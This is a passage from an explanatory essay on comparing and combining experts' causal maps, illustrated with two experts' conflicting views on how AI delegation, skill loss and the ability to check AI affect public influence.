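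Structural similarity, then, doesn't measure agreement about consequences. Computer scientists face a related problem when they test software that infers causal diagrams from data, because an inferred diagram can differ from the true one in many links and still correctly predict the effect of an intervention. *Separation-Based Distance Measures for Causal Graphs* (2025) proposes distances that compare which variables the diagrams imply are connected, which a count of differing links misses. But these measures are for diagrams without feedback loops, and A and B disagree about a loop, so simulation is the better choice for their maps. A simulation result should hold for more than one squashing function.

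### Five positions on the same link

A's map has a negative link from the ability to check AI to delegation. B could disagree with A about this link in several ways, or say nothing about it. The table shows the distance between the signed maps in each case, and the values on B's map when competitive pressure is 1. On A's map, delegation is 0.64 and public influence is −0.19.

| B's position | Distance | Delegation | Public influence |
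|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite sign: better checking raises delegation (+0.5) | 0.050 | 0.45 | −0.14 |
| Reversed: delegation directly weakens checking (−0.5) | 0.050 | 0.54 | −0.29 |
| Denied: checking has no effect on delegation | 0.025 | 0.54 | −0.17 |
| Different strength: the effect is weak (−0.1) | 0 | 0.56 | −0.17 |
| Silence: nobody asked B | 0.025 | Unknown | Unknown |

The formula gives an opposite sign and a reversed link the same distance, although an opposite sign makes B more hopeful than A about public influence and a reversed link makes B much gloomier. *Mental model comparison* also identifies links that run in different directions as a blind spot of current methods. A difference in strength adds nothing to the distance unless the researcher uses weights.

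The researcher should leave a cell blank, rather than enter a zero, until someone has asked the expert about the link. Otherwise, a link the expert never mentioned looks the same as one the expert rejects. If B says that checking has no effect, a follow-up question is worthwhile, because B may think that checking makes some organizations delegate more and others less. That differs from believing that organizations ignore checking, and it would require different evidence.

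### Which disputed links matter most

When experts dispute many links, one way to decide which to study first is to choose an outcome, change one link at a time, rerun the map, and record how much the outcome changes. This is similar to the value of discrimination, which ranks forecasting questions by how much their answers would narrow a disagreement.

The next table does this for all five links on A's map, including the four that A and B share. The middle column shows how much flipping the link's sign changes public influence when pressure is 1. The last column shows how training would affect delegation after the flip. On A's original map, training lowers delegation by 0.11.

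| Link flipped on A's map | Change in public influence | Effect of training on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive pressure → delegation | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Delegation → practiced skill | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| Practiced skill → ability to check AI | +0.33 | −0.09 |
| Ability to check AI → public influence | +0.39 | −0.11 |
| Ability to check AI → delegation | +0.05 | +0.09 |

The link that A and B dispute matters least for public influence, whether links are flipped or removed. Removing it changes public influence by 0.03, while removing any other link changes it by 0.19. But the disputed link matters most for the effect of training on delegation, and it is the only link whose sign determines whether training raises or lowers delegation. The ranking of links therefore depends on the outcome of interest. A government deciding whether to train its staff should look into the dispute between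 A and B, while someone who wants to know whether people will lose influence would learn more by testing the links that both experts take for granted.

Flipping a link is a drastic change, and few people would argue that competition reduces delegation. For a real panel, the researcher should instead replace each link with the versions that other experts gave. If one expert gives the link from delegation to skill a weight of −0.7 and another gives it −0.2, the researcher should try both values.

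Changing one link at a time can miss links that matter in combination. If either of two links is enough to keep a loop going, each may look unimportant when changed alone. Ten disputed links with two versions each have 1,024 (2¹⁰) combinations, which a computer can run quickly on a small map. For larger maps, researchers can use experimental designs that test a well-chosen subset. Lavin and Giabbanelli (2017) examined whether such designs could simplify three published fuzzy cognitive maps with uncertain link strengths, and wrote software that saves time by running maps in parallel. They point out that all links could in principle contribute equally, in which case ranking them would not help.

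### What differences between people's maps track

Lívia Markóczy used causal maps to find out whose beliefs were similar in five Hungarian companies that Western firms had recently bought. She wanted to know whether nationality mattered more than other personal characteristics, such as sex, speaking two languages or being an engineer. In *From demography to cognitive measurements. A personal journey*, she recalls that these characteristics were extremely weakly related to what people believed. Beliefs were far more strongly related to whether someone belonged to the part of the company that the restructuring favored. The essay gives no coefficients, so the size of the difference is unclear, but Markóczy argues that finding this stronger relationship shows the weak results weren't simply a failure of the mapping method.

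Her finding has at least three possible explanations. People may have adopted beliefs that suited their interests, the new owners may have favored departments whose people already thought as they did, or people in the favored departments may have known more about the plans. Following the same people over time would help distinguish these explanations. Markóczy (2001), in *Consensus formation during strategic change*, followed three organizations through major changes and found that people's beliefs converged.

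Experts' maps can also differ because of their work experience. Laukkanen compared the maps of managers in two related industries in *Comparative Cause Mapping of Organizational Cognitions* (1994) and found causal thinking typical of each industry. The industries themselves may work differently, so the managers didn't necessarily disagree. Maps that people draw of their own lives can differ for the same reason. *Automatic Generation of Individual Fuzzy Cognitive Maps from Longitudinal Data* (2022) cites studies in which the existence and strength of links varied widely between individuals. For example, some people overeat when stressed and others don't. A nurse and a loan officer who draw different maps of AI at work may both be right about their own workplaces, so a researcher should ask them to describe the same kind of organization before counting their differences as disagreement.

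Published comparisons of this kind for experts on AI's effects on society are hard to find, even from 2025 and 2026. Recent work offers more methods than applications. *Measuring Similarity in Causal Graphs* (2025), for example, provides a framework for comparing both the meaning and the structure of causal diagrams. A study could recruit five people from AI companies and five from universities, measure the distance between every pair of maps, and subtract the average within-group distance from the average between-group distance. Ten people can be divided into two groups of five in 126 ways, so the researcher can repeat the calculation for each one. If the real division gives a larger difference than nearly all the others, the maps probably differ by employer or by something correlated with it. The researcher should also record each person's discipline, experience and financial stake in AI,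 because company staff may be mostly engineers and the academics mostly social scientists.

Markóczy later gave up on causal mapping for most purposes. Her method took 90 minutes of each person's time, and some of the statistical tests ran for days. She concluded that people can report their beliefs about what causes what in a simple questionnaire, and that experiments are better for anything they can't report about themselves. A questionnaire would take less of busy AI experts' time, but its author has to list the links in advance and may not know which ones the experts would raise. To save time, a study could map the beliefs of a few experts from each discipline, find the links on which the results depend, and send everyone else a short questionnaire about those.

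## Combining several experts' causal judgments

A government that consults A and B about training its staff can make only one decision, so it may ask the researcher for one map instead of two. Combining experts' judgments, or aggregation, works best when the experts know different parts of a system or differ only about how strong a link is. When they disagree about a link's sign, as A and B do, the combined map may be one that neither of them believes.

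### Averaging the links

The simplest method is to average the experts' link matrices. Adigun and colleagues give each expert a weight, with all the weights adding up to one, and calculate each link on the combined map as

combined link = w₁e₁ + w₂e₂ + … + wₘeₘ

where e₁ is the first expert's value for the link, w₁ is that expert's weight, and m is the number of experts.

If A's and B's maps get equal weight, the four links they agree on keep their values, while the disputed link becomes 0.5 × (−0.5) + 0.5 × 0.5, or zero. The feedback loop disappears, although both experts believe there is one. With competitive pressure at 1, delegation settles at 0.54 on the combined map, compared with 0.64 on A's map and 0.45 on B's.

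Expert A thinks training staff to check AI will lower delegation, and expert B thinks it will raise it. The averaged map has no link from the ability to check AI to delegation, so on that map training has no effect on delegation. Both experts would reject that answer, even though it is close to the average of their forecasts.

Averages can also hide disagreement within a larger panel. If six experts give a link −0.5 and four give it +0.5, the average is −0.1, the same as if all ten thought the effect was negative and weak. Averaging is easier to defend when the experts agree on the sign. If one gives a link −0.7 and another gives it −0.5, the map can reasonably show −0.6. In either case, the researcher should publish the individual values next to the average.

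Adigun and colleagues also propose weights that change with the question. They borrow the legal idea that evidence is relevant if it concerns the matter at hand and could change what we believe about it. They start with an ordinary mixture, compare its long-run prediction with the prediction from each expert's map, and give more weight to experts whose predictions are further from the mixture's.

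This keeps unusual views from disappearing into the average, but an expert can be far from the consensus because she has noticed something or because she is wrong. The rule can also override the researcher's judgment about how much weight each expert should get. In one test, an expert who started with half the total weight ended up with between 8% and 13%, depending on the question. Adigun and colleagues say that separate weights for credibility could correct for such problems, but they gave every expert the same credibility.

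In another test, they asked what happens as a person ages. The ordinary mixture predicted no risk of stroke, while the reweighted one predicted a recurring risk. The second answer is clearly better, but the paper reports no general measure of accuracy, and its seven experts were random variations on one stroke map. The method would also make little difference for A and B. If we compare their own maps with the average, A gets a weight of about 0.53 and B about 0.47, which leaves the disputed link at −0.03.

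### When silence counts as "no effect"

Experts' matrices must have the same rows and columns to be averaged, so Adigun and colleagues add a row and a column of zeros for each concept an expert left out. Suppose B adds customer trust to his map and gives the link from delegation to trust a weight of −0.6. A left trust out, so A's matrix gets a zero for that link, and the average is −0.3. If B were the only one of ten experts to include trust, the average would be −0.06, and readers would probably conclude that the panel considered the effect negligible.

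Averaging only the values of experts who drew the link will probably give too high an estimate, because people who believe in an effect are more likely to mention it. The researcher should go back to the other experts and ask them about the link.

Friedenberg and Halpern (2018) build this distinction into the map in *Combining the Causal Judgments of Experts with Possibly Different Focus Areas*. For each concept, an expert lists every possible cause she has considered, including those she rejected. She counts as denying a cause only if she considered and rejected it.

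They use the lists to decide whose account to accept. In their example, one expert on a chemical reaction has considered temperature and says that the amounts of two ingredients must add up to at least 5 when it is cool and 9 when it is freezing. A second expert has not considered temperature and says the threshold is always 5. The first expert can explain this by supposing that the second made her observations in cool conditions, so the combined model uses the first expert's account. For the production of one of the ingredients, the second expert is the one who considered temperature, so the model uses her account.

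A similar approach might settle the dispute between A and B. Suppose a third expert has considered whether hospitals test their doctors' ability to catch AI errors. She thinks that hospitals cut back on AI when the test results are poor, while hospitals that never test don't notice the problem and delegate more to AI. If A has been thinking of hospitals that don't test and B of hospitals that do, her account explains both of their views. It would not settle the dispute if A had already considered testing and concluded that hospitals ignore the results.

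### Voting on each link

A panel can vote on which links exist instead of averaging their strengths. In this example, three links would together form a loop, but each of the three experts accepts only two of them, so no expert's map contains a loop.

| Link | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation → loss of skill | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Loss of skill → weak checking | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
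| Weak checking → delegation | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The experts vote two to one for each link, but together the links form a loop that all three reject. *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) describes the same problem using the example of experts who advise an aid agency on crop yields, famine and political conflict.

They then prove that the problem is not peculiar to majority voting. They set four conditions for a voting rule:

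- It works for any combination of loop-free maps.
- The combined map is also loop-free.
- The decision on each link depends only on the votes on that link, and the rule doesn't favor "yes" over "no" or the reverse.
- No single expert always determines the result.

Each condition sounds reasonable, but no rule can satisfy all four if there are three or more concepts. The proof is related to Kenneth Arrow's theorem about elections, which shows that no method of combining voters' rankings satisfies a similar list of conditions.

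A group that still wants a rule must weaken a condition, for example by requiring more than a simple majority. With m concepts, such a rule is certain to avoid loops only if each link needs the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. For five concepts, that is more than 80%. A loop among five concepts has at most five links, so if fewer than 20% of the experts reject each link, fewer than 100% reject at least one link. At least one expert must then accept the whole loop, which can't happen if every expert's map is loop-free.

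The drawback is that the map would have very few links. With a panel of 20, each link would need 17 votes on a five-concept map and all 20 votes on a 20-concept map. In the three-expert example, no link would survive.

Another option is to vote on the links in order and skip any link that would complete a loop. If the experts vote in the order of the table, they accept the first two links and skip the third. If they start at the bottom, they skip the first link instead. Whoever sets the order can therefore influence the result. The group could also choose the loop-free map that differs least from all the experts' maps, but here each expert's own map is equally close, so the three maps tie.

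Voting on single links can also miss something that everyone believes. Suppose three experts agree that delegation reduces public influence, but one thinks this happens through loss of skill, another through a smaller tax base, and the third through dependence on a few companies. Each link gets only one vote, so a majority map would be empty. Bradley and colleagues recognize this problem but don't offer a solution. A researcher could first ask the experts to vote on whether delegation reduces public influence by any route, then record the routes separately.

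### Loops and dates

Bradley and colleagues consider allowing loops in the combined map, but think this would depart too far from the usual view that causation isn't circular. Feedback is often central to social change, though, and both A and B believe in it. The loop in the three-expert example might be real, with each expert overlooking a different part of it. But the vote isn't evidence for that, because each expert rejected one of the links.

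Giving each concept a date resolves much of this conflict, as it would in the MTAIR model, because no arrow then has to point back in time. Bradley and colleagues show that if all the experts agree on the order of events and accept that causes come before their effects, no voting threshold, however low, can produce a loop. But the experts would then have to vote on more links and roughly agree on how long each effect takes.

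Voting also works if we can order the experts so that, for each link, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. With an odd number of experts, the majority map is then the middle expert's map. Such an ordering might exist if the experts differ mainly in how much they think AI affects everything, but it probably won't exist for a mixed panel of economists and engineers.

### Pooling probabilities first

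Bradley and colleagues explain why working out causal structure from experts' averaged probabilities fails. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability don't affect each other. One gives each a probability of 20%, and the other gives each 60%. If both experts treat the two as independent, they put the chance of both happening at 4% and 36%, which averages to 20%. But the average probability of each is 40%, so independence would put the chance of both at 16%. The averaged probabilities therefore make drought and instability look related, though both experts think they aren't.

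| | Drought | Instability | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 20% | 20% | 4% |
| Expert 2 | 60% | 60% | 36% |
| Average | 40% | 40% | 20% |

If the two events were independent, the average probability of both would be 40% × 40%, or 16%. It is actually 20%, so drought and instability appear to be linked in the averaged numbers. This happens because a drought would suggest that the second, more pessimistic expert is right, which would make instability more likely too. A researcher who inferred causes from these averages might draw a link that both experts reject.

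Other ways of pooling probabilities have similar trouble preserving independence. Christian Genest and Carl Wagner proved this for many of them in 1984 and concluded that preserving independence wasn't a reasonable demand. Bradley and colleagues think it is reasonable when the independence rests on a causal judgment that all the experts share. Giving the experts fixed weights is also a problem, because a climatologist should count for more on rainfall than on political conflict.

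They therefore propose two stages. The panel first uses one of the rules above to agree on a causal map that has no loops and leaves out the strengths of the links. The experts then give the probability of each event under every combination of its direct causes, and the researcher averages these probabilities one at a time, weighting the experts differently on different subjects. This also requires fewer and simpler judgments. In their famine example, which has four variables with two levels each, an expert gives 9 probabilities instead of the 15 needed to cover every combination of events.

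However, the first stage records only whether a link exists, and A and B both think that checking affects delegation. With dates added to remove the loop, they would agree on the entire map. Their disagreement would appear only in the second stage. Suppose A gives heavy delegation a 70% chance if checking is weak and 30% if it is strong, while B gives 30% and 70%. Both averages are 50%, so checking again appears to have no effect.

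The second stage is also awkward for experts who were outvoted. Suppose an expert thinks that tight budgets cause both weak checking and heavy delegation, and that checking itself has no effect on delegation. If asked how likely heavy delegation is when checking is weak, she could give a high number, because weak checking is a sign of a tight budget. She could also answer as if someone had weakened checking on purpose, and expect no change in delegation. Or she could answer as if the majority's map were correct. Bradley and colleagues describe all three interpretations, so researchers who use their method should tell experts which one to use.

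### Merging maps that fit together

In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments* (2020), Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern take a more cautious approach and merge models only if they are compatible. They first presented this approach in a shorter conference paper in 2018. Their models have no loops, and each variable has an equation that gives its value in terms of its causes.

Two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model's account of its causes matches the other's or adds detail to it. The variable must also have the same value in both models whenever the other shared variables do. The merged model uses the more detailed account of each variable. For example, it can keep "hours of practice" between delegation and skill even if only one expert included that step. Looser definitions allow one expert to include causes that the other unknowingly held constant.

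Merging models works particularly well when experts study neighboring parts of a causal chain. In an example that Alrajeh and colleagues take from criminology, one expert explains how arrest policy affects domestic violence and the likelihood of an arrest. The other explains how an arrest affects later violence through legal penalties and social disapproval. The merged model links arrest policy to later violence, a path neither expert had covered alone. A study of AI could similarly combine a labor economist's account of how firms lose skills with a political scientist's account of what happens when officials depend on contractors.

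Alrajeh and colleagues argue that their method meets all of Bradley and colleagues' conditions except the one about not favoring "yes" or "no", which they consider unreasonable. But the method also seems to fail the first condition, which requires a rule to work for any combination of maps, because it does not merge incompatible ones. Leaving those maps unmerged is still sensible. A and B would fail the compatibility test even with dates added, because they disagree about the direction of an effect.

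Alrajeh and colleagues use confidence weights when experts' models are incompatible. The policymaker assigns each expert a probability of being right. The researchers treat these probabilities as independent and consider every group of experts who could all be right. In a version of the famine example, the first expert thinks political conflict causes famine by reducing crop yields. The second thinks conflict causes famine directly. The third agrees with the second but adds that government corruption causes the conflict. The second and third models are compatible with each other, but the first is incompatible with both. The policymaker gives the three experts confidence values of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5, respectively.

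| Who is right | Calculation | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Only expert 1 | 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Only expert 2 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |
| Only expert 3 | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Experts 2 and 3 | 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.18 | 0.32 |

The four results add up to 0.56, and dividing each by 0.56 gives the last column. To evaluate an action, the policymaker adds up the shares of the models in which it works and weighs the total against the action's cost. Suppose ending corruption would prevent a famine in every model that includes corruption. Its chance of working is then (0.12 + 0.18) / 0.56, or 54%. If ending the conflict would prevent a famine in all the models, its chance is 100%, even though the experts disagree about why.

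That 100% depends on assuming that at least one of the three experts is right. The calculation leaves out the possibility that all three are wrong, which has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5, or 12%, before the division. A policymaker should probably keep that possibility in the total, because the long-run effects of AI are so poorly understood. The independence assumption is also doubtful for experts who have read the same papers. The confidence values are hard to choose because experts on slow social change have almost no record of past forecasts.

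### Evidence that pooled maps do better

The best-known evidence for pooling comes from fisheries. In *Wisdom of Stakeholder Crowds in Complex Social-ecological Systems*, Aminpour, Gray and colleagues (2020) averaged causal maps drawn by people who use a fishery. The averaged map of a diverse crowd performed better than those of more uniform groups. *A long road to shared understanding*, an account of the project by its researchers, describes such maps as very similar to those of trained experts. The researchers compare this result to Francis Galton's report from a country fair, where 787 people guessed the weight of an ox and their average was off by only one pound.

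Averaging the maps from a larger sample could give a worse result than averaging those from a smaller one. The pattern reversed when the researchers averaged the maps within each type of user first, and then across types. One likely reason is that people in the same line of work share some mistakes, and a large group's mistakes dominate a simple average.

Averaging within groups before averaging across them can change the result a lot. Suppose 80 engineers give a link a strength of 0.1, 10 nurses give it 0.9, and 10 teachers give it 0.6. The simple average is 0.23, while the average of the three group averages is 0.53. Averaging by group would make the estimate more accurate if the engineers shared a blind spot, but less accurate if only they understood the link.

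In a later study, *The diversity bonus in pooling local knowledge about complex problems*, Aminpour and colleagues (2021) compared groups' maps with a model used to manage fisheries. They again found that diversity helped, as long as the researchers combined the knowledge properly.

These findings support recruiting people from several fields and occupations for a study of AI, but they don't show that the average of the experts' maps would be accurate. Researchers could check the pooled fishery maps against established scientific knowledge, and nothing comparable exists for AI's effect on public influence in 2050. Averages also work best when people make independent errors around a single true value. If A is right about some hospitals and B about others, an average near zero could be correct for the country as a whole but wrong for nearly every hospital.

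### Keeping rival maps

Sometimes a researcher can help a policymaker without combining the maps, by keeping a few rival ones and looking for actions that work on all of them. The next table does this for A and B, with competitive pressure set to 1. Training is a constant push of 0.3 on the ability to check AI, as before. Regular practice without AI is the same push on practiced skill. The last action halves competitive pressure.

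| Action | Delegation: A | Delegation: B | Delegation: averaged map | Influence: A | Influence: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.64 | 0.45 | 0.54 | −0.19 | −0.14 |
| Train staff to check AI | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Regular practice without AI | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.54 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| Halve competitive pressure | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.29 | −0.12 | −0.08 |

All three actions raise public influence on both maps, and training raises it most. A government that mainly wants to protect public influence could therefore start training before anyone settles the dispute. If it wants less delegation, only reducing competitive pressure works on both maps. The averaged map would show training and practice making no difference to delegation, hiding the experts' disagreement. The table can't show which action is the best value, because a push of 0.3 may be cheap for one concept and very expensive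 for another.

Alrajeh and colleagues find a shared action in a similar way. They built two models of how prisoners become radicalized, one for a Pennsylvania prison and one for the Texas prison system, using a published description of both. The models give different causes for disorder in prison, but their accounts of the boundary between prisoners and outside radical groups are compatible. The researchers conclude that changing the rules on street clothing or religious services could affect radicalization in both models, whatever causes the disorder.

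Using rival maps also has drawbacks. No action is likely to work on every map from a large panel, so the researcher again has to choose one map from each group of similar ones, which can exclude a lone expert who is right. An action that does fairly well on every map may also do much worse than the best action for the correct map. If nothing works on all the maps, the government can use confidence weights instead, or try the action in a few hospitals first, which would also provide evidence about the disputed link.

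The maps also need to differ on the links that a recommendation depends on. A and B agree that the public gains influence when staff can check AI, and the case for training depends on that link. Suppose a third expert thinks that better checking gives officials more control over AI but gives voters no more control over officials. On her map, training doesn't increase public influence. Before recommending an action that works on every map, the researcher should remove each shared link in turn and see whether the action still works. If it doesn't, the researcher should look for an expert who doubts that link and add that expert's map.
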